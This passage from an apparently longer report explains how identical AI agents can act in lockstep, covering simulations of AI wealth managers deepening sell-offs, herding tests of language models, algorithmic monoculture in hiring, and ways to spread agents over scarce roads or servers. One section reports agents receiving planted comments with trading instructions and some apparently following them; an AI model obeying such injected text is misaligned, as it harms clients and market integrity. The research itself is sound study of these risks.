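When the agents' limits are far apart, a small shock soon stops setting off new sales, though a large one still does a lot of damage. Identical limits have no effect until the market reaches them, and then every agent sells at once. Such a market could have many bad days without a mass sale and still be one percentage point from a crash.

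Other rules sell a little after every fall instead of waiting for a limit. If a 1% fall leads to sales that lower prices by a further *κ*%, those losses lead to more sales and another *κ*²%, and so on. The total fall, in percent, is

1 + *κ* + *κ*² + … = 1/(1 − *κ*)

At *κ* = 0.5, the sales double the original fall, and at 0.8 they make it five times as large. At 1 or above, each round of selling causes at least as large a fall as the last, so the fall doesn't stop on its own. Saurabh Kohli derives this multiplier for AI agents that manage savings and shows that *κ* rises in proportion to the agents' share of the market if nothing else changes. If *κ* is 0.5 when agents manage 10% of the market, it reaches 1 when they manage 20%.

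### Portfolio insurance in 1987

Investors can all sell at the same time without AI. In the 1980s, large investors used formulas called portfolio insurance to limit their losses. In a simple version, an investor has $100, never wants to have less than $80, and keeps three times the difference, or $60, in shares. If shares fall by 10%, those shares are worth $54 and the investor has $94 in all. The difference is now $14, so the formula allows only $42 in shares and the investor sells $12 worth.

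By October 1987, investors were managing $60–90 billion of shares with formulas that triggered sales as prices fell, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling, according to studies that Kohli cites. On 19 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 22.6% in a day. Economists disagree about how much of the crash the formulas caused, and share prices also fell in countries where investors made little use of them. But investors who used the formulas did sell during the crash, and each had a good reason to want protection against losses.

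### A simulation of AI wealth managers

In October 2026, Kohli published a simulation of a market in which conversational AI agents manage people's savings. Each agent forms a view of which shares will do well, adjusts its client's portfolio, checks the risk and trades. It checks the risk every day but revises its view only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after a big market move.

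Half the agents have a volatility target, a rule that cuts holdings when prices swing more widely. If a client's target is 12% and measured volatility reaches 24%, the agent sells half of the client's shares. Three in ten have a loss rule, which halves holdings once the client's savings are more than 15% below their peak.

The market consists of shares in 20 large US companies. Kohli built its price history from blocks of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022. The blocks average 20 days, so turbulent days still come in clusters. The agents' trades move prices further, in proportion to the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling, so four times the net sales cause twice the fall. In the main runs, agents manage 5% of the market.

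Kohli based the agents' similarity on real data. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and two clients picked at random would have the same provider 66% of the time. The simulation assumes that 60% of the variation in an agent's view comes from its AI model and 40% from the client's circumstances. It also assumes, from the trading experiments by Ross and colleagues, that different providers' models have a correlation of 0.48. The average correlation between two agents' views is therefore

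0.6 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.48) ≈ 0.49

The estimate of about two independent investors is one divided by that correlation. It rises to 2.7 if we use the market shares of companies that supply AI models to businesses, which are less concentrated. Even with an unlimited number of equal providers, it would be only 3.5.

To measure extreme selling, Kohli recorded how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down over five days, and took the level that only one five-day period in a hundred exceeded. That level was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%, rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the agents' share.

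The agents' speed also increased extreme selling. Kohli compared them with an older kind of automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on a staggered schedule. The agents' extreme selling was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, though the comparison is imprecise. At 5% adoption, for example, the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79.

But extreme selling did not rise when more clients relied on the same provider. If anything, it fell slightly, which is surprising if the agents amount to only two investors.

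### Shared views and shared rules

This is because the two investors have similar opinions about shares, and they mostly act on those opinions by moving money from one share to another. If every agent decides that banks will do better than oil companies, they all sell oil shares and buy bank shares. Oil shares fall and bank shares rise, but the market as a whole may hardly move.

When prices start to swing, agents with a volatility target sell shares in both banks and oil companies. Even agents that disagree about which is the better investment will sell both on the same afternoon.

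Kohli tested this by making agents act more boldly on their views. Extreme moves in individual shares, relative to the market, grew from 3.3% to 4.5%, but extreme selling of the whole market barely changed. Shared views therefore made agents crowd into and out of particular shares, while synchronized automation caused the market-wide selling.

The same distinction shows up in the remedies that Kohli tried:

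| Change to the agents | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change |
| Views that depend more on the client | Up 6% |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | Up 12% |
| Sales spread over five days | Down 24% |
| A limit on the agents' total trading in a rush | Down 35% |
| Risk settings that vary between agents | Down 52% |
| The last three together | Down 63% |

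The limit on total trading, which Kohli calls a participation breaker, takes effect once the agents' trades pass 20% of a normal day's volume, and then holds them to 10%. Used alone, it was active on about 15% of days. When the agents also varied their risk settings and spread out their sales, as in a staged evacuation, it was active on fewer than 1%. The combination had no measurable cost for clients, who would still have had protection against losses.

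The best remedy depended on which rule the agents followed. Varying the settings cut extreme selling by 65% when every agent had a volatility target but had no clear effect when they all had a loss rule. Spreading out sales worked better for loss rules, which make agents sell a large amount at once.

Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by another 8.6 percentage points. The three remedies together reduced this extra fall to about 2.5 points, with a wide margin of error. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents slightly raised the market's lowest point, because they sold early and had begun buying again before prices reached it.

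### Which results depend on the assumptions

The square-root result comes largely from the assumption that prices respond to the square root of net sales. In another version, Kohli made price changes proportional to sales and gave every agent a risk rule. Raising the agents' share from 5% to 20% then increased extreme selling 3.4 times, from 3.1% to 10.5%. A square-root relationship would have only doubled it.

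The finding about providers may also not hold outside the simulation. Every simulated agent measured volatility in the same way, whichever company supplied its AI model, so adding providers could not make the risk rules more varied. Using more providers could help if real models recommend different limits to their clients, but the models might all suggest the same round number.

Concentration did matter when one provider's model went wrong. Kohli gave all of one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider's agents received the false information, the market fell by more than 1.2% in both cases.

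*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) instead recommends limiting shared dependence on any single AI model before a crisis. Its argument is mathematical, with illustrative numbers, and concerns a fault or shock that reaches every agent built on one model. Kohli's results also favour having more providers for that kind of failure. The disagreement is about ordinary sell-offs, in which the models work properly and the risk rules cause the damage.

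The 63% reduction is more robust than the other results. It stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli changed 14 assumptions one at a time, including how strongly prices respond to sales and how quickly they recover. In a harsher test, in which trades moved prices much more when markets were turbulent, one of three simulated markets collapsed without the remedies and none did with them.

All of these tests are simplified, however. Their agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models. The simulated markets have no other investors who might buy when the agents sell too much, or sell ahead of them. Nobody knows how much of the real market identical AI agents will manage.

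A different simulation suggests that spreading out sales doesn't always prevent a crash. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 200 agents crashed the market in about nine runs out of ten when they sold everything after a headline, but never when each agent split its sale into four orders. With 400 agents, the market crashed every time, even when the sales were split up. Halting trading when prices fell wasn't enough either. In a crash that began for other reasons, 400 agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%, even though trading stopped twice per run.

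### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

Economists usually use "herding" only for investors who ignore their own information and copy other people's trades. By that definition, AI agents may herd less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested four language models in an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Traders took turns buying or selling an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see the earlier trades and had a private signal that was right 70% of the time.

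The agents acted on their own signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The professionals let the trading history override their signals in around 20% of decisions. The agents did so in no more than about 9%, and in those cases they traded against the crowd.

This was not always good judgement. In one session, four of the six previous traders had sold and the price had dropped to 15.52. An agent with a bad signal calculated that the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and bought it. It had overlooked what the other traders' sales implied about their signals. When Hansen and Lee told the agents when copying others would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions in one version of the experiment and earned about four times as much. Firms that train agents to maximize profit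 might therefore reintroduce herding.

The experiment also gave each trader a separate signal, so agents that trusted their own information could still act differently. A million copies that read the same headline can all make the same trade even if each ignores the others. Hansen and Lee say their study doesn't address this kind of monoculture. They did find that the models made very few rational choices when red meant good news and green meant bad news, even though the colours didn't affect the odds, and copies might share this quirk.

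Agents may also get their information from the same places. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* studies agents that look things up in overlapping sources. Kohli's simulation has no such link between agents.

Ross and colleagues found that more capable models trade more alike, which is closer to the problem of identical copies. The evidence is thin because the 21 pairs they compared come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs.

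Similar behaviour can also be useful. Ross and colleagues put language-model agents in a simulated market with good information about an asset's value. As agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed that value more closely. The agents all bought when the price was below the asset's value and sold when it was above, which pushes the price back toward that value.

The benefit disappeared when every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only these agents, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so some agents may have been following those instructions. Even so, the same agents could steady or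 disrupt a market, depending on whether their shared information was true.

The design of the AI also matters. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Q-learning programs, which learn from repeated rewards. The Q-learning programs coordinated well but were prone to extreme behaviour resembling a bank run. The language models were less prone to this, but their choices were varied and hard to predict.

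### Warnings and evidence from real markets

In April 2025, the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the whole UK financial system warned that AI could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions. Its report, *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), gives several possible causes, including reliance on a few AI models or data sets. In a crisis, firms that had borrowed to buy the same assets might all have to sell them at once, and each might fail to allow for the others' sales.

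The committee also saw possible benefits. AI could help firms manage risk and avoid forced sales, and more personalized investments could make portfolios less alike. The committee noted that trading by autonomous AI did not yet appear to be widespread.

In June 2026, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Bank was working with other central banks on simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of a mechanism that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

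The warnings continued in November. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, talked about traders who rely on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). The Bank of England's committee again examined how agents at different firms might respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Human traders told St. Clair that they expected to keep their jobs for a while (*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, 2026).

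No published investigation appears to have traced a market fall to identical AI agents. The 2010 Flash Crash, which Ross and colleagues cite as a warning, briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, but it involved older trading algorithms. The lack of a known case is only weakly reassuring, because hardly anyone is in a position to find one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, found no study that had measured herding among agents in live markets.

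The usual warning signs, such as volatility, might not reveal the risk of agents selling at once. In one of Kohli's simulated markets, annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents managed 15% of the market, even though their extreme selling was worst at that share. Kohli proposes that regulators track the agents' combined trades, which firms could report without revealing any client's account. Across 240 simulated markets, a measure based on those trades and public prices explained 56% of the variation in later extreme selling, while the concentration of AI providers explained none.

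## What diversity among agents does and does not achieve

In Saurabh Kohli's simulated market, varying the agents' risk settings halved extreme selling, but spreading clients over ten AI providers had no measurable effect. The benefit of diversity therefore depends on how the agents differ.

Agents can differ in their models, their decision rules, their information or their timing. Diversity in models means that households use agents running on different AI systems. With diverse decision rules, agents respond differently to the same facts, so that one recommends leaving at a 5% chance of flooding and another at 15%. With diverse information, they see different facts, and with diverse timing, they act at different moments. Each kind weakens part of the argument that sensible choices can add up to disaster:

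| What differs | Premise it weakens | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Agents turn the signal into the same action | The models give the same answer |
| Decision rules or thresholds | Agents turn the signal into the same action | The danger passes every agent's threshold |
| Information | A common signal reaches all the agents | Separate facts favour the same option |
| Timing | Agents act before they can see the combined result | Too many people must get out before the deadline |

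None of these changes how much traffic a road can carry.

### How much different models can help

The two-road game shows what diversity in models can achieve at best. Suppose that all copies of one model choose the same road, each model is equally likely to pick either road, and every model has the same number of users. With *k* models, two randomly chosen agents share a model with probability 1/*k*. If *c* is the correlation between different models' choices, the average correlation in a large population is 1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*c*. Multiplying that by 40 minutes gives the expected delay:

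| Equally popular models | Delay if models choose independently | Delay if models' choices have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 8 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 4 minutes | 22 minutes |

Ten fully independent models are far worse at preventing correlated failure than a million copies of one model that each flip a coin to decide what to do. Real models are also not fully independent. In the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues, averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the variance that remained in a single model after accounting for its response to mispricing.

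Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found a similar limit among agents that forecast events. Training models on people's preferences between answers made their errors more alike. Mixing different models was the best remedy they tried, and it cut the correlation between errors from 0.68 to 0.40. By the formula for the effective number of independent decisions, ten forecasters are then equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, up from 1.4.

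### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

The best-known theoretical argument for diversity is about hiring rather than a crisis. Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. To rank the candidates, a firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

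Suppose there are three candidates and only one of them is any good. In a standard model of imperfect rankings, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let that factor be 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.45 for the algorithm. An evaluator then ranks the good candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.5% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring that candidate depends on what both firms use:

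| This firm uses | The other firm uses | This firm's chance of hiring the good candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Evaluator | 44.2% |
| Algorithm | Evaluator | 46.5% |
| Evaluator | Algorithm | 43.0% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 43.9% |

The algorithm improves a firm's chances whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 43.9% chance of hiring the good candidate, slightly below the 44.2% it had with separate evaluators. When both firms use one ranking, they both miss the good candidate whenever that ranking puts the candidate last. With separate evaluators, the second firm's ranking can correct the first firm's mistake.

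Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking must be better on average than its second choice, which makes a fresh opinion valuable. Second, the firm choosing second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is more likely to be left.

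The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator, because an independent opinion has value. At some level of accuracy, the firm becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, it would do better using an evaluator if its rival also used one, because the competition would be weaker. Both firms are therefore better off with two evaluators than with two copies of the algorithm. This remains true when the algorithm is slightly more accurate, although both firms now strictly prefer the algorithm.

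The harm from sharing an algorithm can be confined to a narrow range of accuracy. In the example with three candidates, sharing the algorithm is better than using two evaluators once it ranks the good candidate first more than about 62% of the time. Some other models of ranking errors don't meet the conditions. In one, sharing makes no difference, and in another, a firm choosing second can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

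### Two sources of information

Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which the gain comes from diverse information. Half of all job seekers are highly productive, and each of two firms wants to hire a quarter of the pool. An AI agent screens applicants for each firm by reading either their CVs or their letters. The two sources are equally informative. Each gives a score of 1 for a highly productive worker and 0 for anyone else, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

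If both agents read the CVs, their scores for each applicant are identical. The firms together need half the pool, so they make offers to the half with scores above 0.5. Highly productive workers make up 69% of the people they hire.

If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, the noise in their scores is independent. The firms then make many of their offers to different people, so each can fill its jobs while being more selective. Each makes offers to the roughly 31% of applicants who score above about 1.05, and 73% of its hires are highly productive. The firms gain four highly productive workers per hundred hires without a better model or more accurate documents.

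But the two agents have to read different sources. If they are copies, they face the same difficulty as any identical players who need to choose differently, and both may read the CVs.

### How large the loss can be

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. In one with three candidates, sharing the algorithm lowered the total quality of hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average hire was worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators.

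In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that when no firm wants to change its source of advice, the firms' hires are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of sources. The result holds for any number of firms and sources, as long as no candidate has a negative value and each source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly.

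This follows from comparing the firms' actual hires with the group they would hire under the best arrangement. If other firms have already hired at least half of that group's value by the time each firm's turn comes, the actual hires are worth at least half the best total. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when each firm chooses, and firms could expect to gain at least that much by switching to the sources they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, their actual hires must already be worth at least that much.

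The guarantee weakens if advice is biased. It falls from a half to a fifth if a source can be up to twice as likely to rank a pair of candidates in the wrong order as in the right order. If rankings can be arbitrarily bad, there is no fixed guarantee, and the possible loss grows with the number of firms.

Robert Kleinberg and colleagues find their result reassuring for hiring, but it has little bearing on evacuations. Firms in this market take turns, and a candidate leaves the list once hired, so two firms can never hire the same person. Drivers who choose a road at the same moment can all crowd onto the same one. A factor of two can also be disastrous. With two hours before a fire arrived, it meant that 2,000 cars escaped instead of 4,000.

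### When the better model becomes common

Chong and colleagues studied what happens when a better model spreads through a population of agents that need to avoid crowding. Their agents played the minority game, in which the less popular of two sides wins, with some running a stronger model and the rest a weaker one.

The weaker agents lean slightly toward one side, which they choose with probability 1/2 + *e*. The number *e* measures how predictable they are. An agent running the stronger model notices this and chooses the other side with probability *q*, which measures how reliable it is. If *e* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.8, and the weaker agents lean toward A, 100 agents divide on average like this:

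| Agents running the stronger model | Agents on side A | Agents on side B | Winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 44 | B |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | A |

The stronger model's users mostly choose B, which wins only while they are rare. Their advantage disappears when their pull toward B equals the weaker agents' pull toward A. If *f* is the share of agents running the stronger model, that happens when (2*q* − 1)*f* = 2*e*(1 − *f*), which gives a threshold of

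*f*\* = 2*e*/(2*e* + 2*q* − 1)

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A more reliable model has a lower threshold. If *q* were 1, the advantage would disappear once a sixth of the agents used the model.

Past the threshold, the stronger agents could still come out ahead by randomizing. Each would need to replace its choice with a coin flip about two thirds of the time when half the population uses the model, and 96% of the time when nine tenths do.

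The experiment had 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw which side had won the last three rounds, along with its own record. Chong and colleagues ran 100 rounds at a time and analysed the last 50. A win scored 1 and a loss −1, and the table shows how much better the Pro agents scored per round:

| Agents running Pro, out of 11 | Pro's advantage | Pro's advantage when every agent had a private random number |
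|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.24 |

The advantage disappeared once two agents had the stronger model, and it reversed when six did. All-Pro groups also did worse than all-Flash-Lite groups, losing 0.40 points per agent each round, while the Flash-Lite groups lost 0.26.

The private numbers were meant to make the Pro agents act less alike. With two or six Pro agents, the correlation between their choices fell, but they never regained a clear advantage. The agents could use the number however they liked, and few seem to have used it. The Pro agents' choices matched the rule "choose A if the number is below one half" 58% of the time and the Flash-Lite agents' 52%, when chance would give 50%. Yet Flash-Lite agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations. The failure is therefore weak evidence against private randomness,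 and it fits the finding that many agents need a rule for using a random number.

The study is too small to establish much. Each result comes from one to three runs with one pair of models, and the single Pro agent's advantage of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13. The reversal could have occurred even if Pro wasn't predicting the weaker agents. Six of the 11 agents are a majority, so they will tend to lose if they share any rule. This would produce a disadvantage of 0.28, close to the measured 0.33.

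If the pattern holds more widely, people have a selfish reason to choose an unpopular model, and a population could become more diverse without anyone planning it. But people would have to notice that the popular model was doing badly, and most families evacuate too rarely to find out.

### Different brands can follow the same rule

A household that wants an unusual agent may not get one by switching companies. On one set of test questions, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

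Companies can share blind spots because they share data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether someone with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. The answer depends on why a model fails, and retraining with new random draws can help if the cause is chance in the training process. For one class of training methods, they proved that the probability that all the models fail together falls exponentially with the number of models.

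Training more models on the same data doesn't help if the data are missing something. If a group makes up one in a thousand applicants and a company has 1,000 records, there is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from the group. Every model trained on them may then reject the same qualified people. The chance that five separate sets of 1,000 records would all miss the group is only 0.7%, but it is the same for one set of 5,000. More data reduces this risk, regardless of how many models are trained on it. Similarly, in an evacuation, five different agents that rely on the same map could all send their users to a closed bridge if the map marks it as open.

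A mix of different models can also overload a resource more often than random choice would. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents running small language models from three families competed for a resource with between one and six places. When there was one place and the agents could learn and form groups, they overloaded it 91.5% of the time, compared with about 26% if each had tried for it at random with probability 1/7.

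The paper concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software, but that with five stations they should run diverse models that learn. This comparison changes both the diversity of the agents and whether they learn, because the identical agents in the paper's best result for scarce resources are idealized coin-flippers whose odds match the capacity. Identical agents that learned did worst of all when resources were scarce, so diversity did help among learning agents. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters.

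### When differences do harm

Some emergency tasks require agents to agree. If officials open the inbound lanes of a highway to outbound traffic, every agent must interpret the new lane directions the same way. In a staged evacuation, agents must all read the timetable the same way. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, pairs of different models were better than pairs of copies at choosing different options but worse at choosing the same one. Across all pairs of models, adding human personas didn't help agents choose differently when they needed to, and it made choosing the same option harder.

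Mixing models can also replace good advice with bad. Suppose only one road out of town is safe, and the best model identifies it 95% of the time. If all 4,000 households use copies of that model and the copies always agree, there is a 5% chance that everyone takes the wrong road. If half of the households switch to a model that is right only 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes, the chance of everyone taking the wrong road falls to 1%. But the average number of misdirected households rises from 200 to 500. A town might accept that trade to avoid losing everyone at once, but a household assigned the worse model would have good reason to object.

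Varied thresholds raise a similar problem. If a family is safest leaving once the flood risk reaches 10%, an agent that waits for 15% puts that family in more danger to keep the road clear for others. Different thresholds are easier to defend when they reflect real differences between households, such as how long they need to pack or whether they have a car. Agents can freely vary which of two equally safe roads they choose, because neither choice puts the family in more danger.

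### What happens after everyone picks the same option

Market rules can sometimes undo crowding that diverse models fail to prevent. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a simulation in which 50 agents each hired a trucking company, or carrier, every day for 30 days. The 20 carriers had limited daily capacity. Each agent ranked three, and its load went to the highest-ranked one that still had room. A carrier raised its prices when demand exceeded its capacity and lowered them when it had spare capacity.

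The agents had different goals. Ten put cost first, ten put reliability first, and the others favoured capacity, specialty or a balance of everything. Even so, when the GPT agents could see all 20 carriers, the three most popular received an average of 79% of first choices on the first day. The Claude and Gemini agents had the same favourite as the GPT agents when they faced the same carriers.

The crowding then eased, and by the end of the month the top three carriers' share had fallen to 42%, still above the 18% expected under random choice. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum allowed within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, the favourite took longer to lose customers but ended up with a similar share. They concluded that loads spread out mainly because full carriers turned them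 away, while prices determined how fast this happened. As the loads spread out, average prices rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit and the shippers' average gain fell by half.

They also tried several changes to the market. These are the top three carriers' shares of first choices late in the month, using an average that gives more weight to recent days:

| Market | Top three carriers' share |
|---|---|
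| GPT agents only, no change | 46% |
| Agents split among GPT, Claude and Gemini | 41% |
| Each carrier's remaining capacity shown | 29% |

(The 46% comes from ten runs, and the 42% above from five of them.)

Mixing models had no statistically clear effect, although five runs could easily be too few to detect a modest one. The experiment was also a weak test of diversity, because all the agents had the same style of prompt and kept the same kind of records. Agents that rival companies design separately might differ more. The choice of model did affect the top three carriers' share, which always settled at 25–31% in markets where every agent ran Claude.

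Diverse information worked better. When each GPT agent saw a random selection of at most ten carriers, the share of the top three carriers settled at 26–31%. The favourite was missing from at least half of the lists, so the agents couldn't all choose it. Shorter lists also left shippers better off, because fewer of them bid up the same carriers.

Showing agents each carrier's remaining capacity raised the shippers' average gain from 0.19 to 0.41 and almost eliminated failed shipments. The simulation processed each day's loads one at a time and updated the capacity figures after each one, so later agents could see which carriers were filling up. If all 50 agents had chosen at once, they would all have seen every carrier as empty.

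A town evacuating from a fire has few of these protections. The agents in this market had a month to adjust, and a load that one carrier turned away could go to the next carrier on the list the same day. Households leaving all at once would be like the shippers on the first day, when agents from three companies favoured the same carrier. A car stuck on the valley road also can't switch to its second-choice route.

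## Ways to spread agents across scarce capacity

In the simulated freight market, loads spread out mainly because full carriers refused them. Nobody turns cars away from a full road, so either the drivers or an authority must spread traffic across routes before the trips begin. An authority could assign each agent an option, take reservations, charge a price that rises with use, or send each agent a private recommendation. After an outage, agents can also spread out over time by each waiting a random period before retrying.

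### Assignments, reservations and prices

Central assignment is the simplest of these. In the two-road game, an authority could send odd-numbered drivers to road A and even-numbered drivers to road B, and all 50 trips would take 60 minutes. A timetable for staged departure works the same way. The authority must know how many agents there are and how much each road can carry, it must reach every agent, and the agents must obey. It doesn't have to predict how a model will react to a particular wording, the difficulty that made traffic warnings so unreliable.

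With reservations, agents can request places on the server they prefer until those places run out. In the example with nine jobs and two servers, server A could finish six jobs and server B two. If the operator hands out six places on A and two on B, eight jobs finish, and the ninth agent learns immediately that it must look elsewhere. This works even if all nine agents prefer server A, because the operator handles their requests one at a time.

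The rush may move to the booking system, however, where the fastest agents will get the best places. A careful agent might book both roads for its family and use only one. If every household did this, the roads would be fully booked and half empty. The operator could allow one booking per household, but then it would have to know which agents belong to which household. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents on the open internet, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

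Prices can produce a better split than drivers would settle on by themselves. Suppose road A still takes 20 + 80*p* minutes, where *p* is the share of drivers using it, but road B is now a long bypass that takes 80 minutes however many cars are on it. Drivers will keep choosing road A until it takes 80 minutes too, which happens when three quarters of them use it. Everyone's trip then takes 80 minutes. The average trip for any split is

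*p*(20 + 80*p*) + 80(1 − *p*) = 68.75 + 80(*p* − 3/8)²

The best split therefore puts three eighths of the drivers on road A, where the trip takes 50 minutes, and the rest on the bypass. But anyone on the bypass could save 30 minutes by switching. A toll on road A that drivers consider as bad as a 30-minute delay removes that incentive. The toll also matches the harm done by one more car on road A, which in a large population delays the other drivers there by a total of 30 minutes.

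A price can become another signal that identical agents all respond to in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of agents that shop for insurance or energy. When one seller cuts its price slightly, a large population of agents switches to it. The seller then raises its price, and the agents all move to the next cheapest. A toll that changes only after cars have arrived could send 4,000 household agents back and forth in the same way. To prevent this, the toll has to rise with each booking, which requires the same live record as a reservation system.

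### A private recommendation

The economist Robert Aumann described a gentler method in 1974. A mediator, either a person or a program, picks a plan for the whole group at random, using odds that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to do better by disobeying, given what their own part reveals and assuming that the others obey.

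In the two-road game, the mediator can pick 25 of the 50 drivers at random and recommend road A to them and road B to the other 25. If everyone obeys, each driver takes 60 minutes. A driver who disobeyed alone would be the twenty-sixth car on the other road and take 61.6 minutes, so nobody gains by disobeying. This is slightly better than having each driver flip a coin, which averages 60.8 minutes.

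An even split is a Nash equilibrium anyway, so the mediator has only helped drivers to find it. The value of keeping recommendations private shows up when the split is uneven. Suppose the mediator sends 28 drivers to one road and 22 to the other, and chooses the busier road by a coin flip that it keeps secret. If the drivers knew which road was busier, each of the 28 could cut their trip from 64.8 minutes to 56.8 by switching. They don't know. A driver who receives "road A" has a 56% chance of being on the busier road and a 44% chance of being on the quieter one, where switching would lengthen the trip from 55.2 minutes to 66.4. Obeying gives the shorter trip on average:

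| Split the mediator draws | Expected trip if the driver obeys (min) | Expected trip if only this driver disobeys (min) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 : 25 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| 26 : 24 | 60.1 | 61.5 |
| 28 : 22 | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| 29 : 21 | 61.0 | 60.6 |

At 29 to 21, the odds of being on the busier road are high enough to make disobedience pay. In general, if there are *N* drivers and the busier road has *d* more than half of them, obeying saves

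(80/*N*)(1 − 4*d*²/*N*) minutes

This is positive only when *d* is less than half the square root of *N*. With a million drivers, the limit is 500 cars, so each road's share must lie between 49.95% and 50.05%. The mediator therefore has almost no freedom when the population is large. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites a general proof that when each traveller is too small to affect the traffic, the correlated equilibria of a congestion game are exactly its Nash equilibria. A mediator's advice can help a city's drivers find an equilibrium, but keeping five eighths of them on the bypass requires a toll or a barrier.

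The formula also shows that the incentive to obey is weak in a large population. In a population of a million, a driver who disobeys an even split loses about five thousandths of a second. If every copy of an agent slightly prefers the valley road, that preference will outweigh the recommendation. The developer would have to make agents follow the recommendation unless they have a strong reason not to.

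Real drivers also have different destinations, so the mediator has to ask where they are going. *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013) compares such a mediator to a GPS device that drivers are free to ignore. A driver might gain by lying to it, because a false destination can change the routes it computes for everyone else. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) uses a method from data privacy to limit how much one driver's report can affect other drivers' recommendations. Telling the truth and following the advice is then approximately an equilibrium, and the approximation improves as the number of drivers grows.

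That guarantee applies only when a driver lies alone, so it doesn't cover a company whose identical agents guide half the cars in a city and might all tell the same lie.

### Random delays before retrying

Suppose a million apps lose contact with a service that can accept 10,000 requests a second. When the service comes back, they all retry at the same instant, sending it 100 seconds' worth of work, which can bring it down again. If each app instead waits a random time of up to 200 seconds, or 100 seconds on average, about 5,000 requests arrive each second. That number typically varies by about 70 either way, so the service stays far below its limit.

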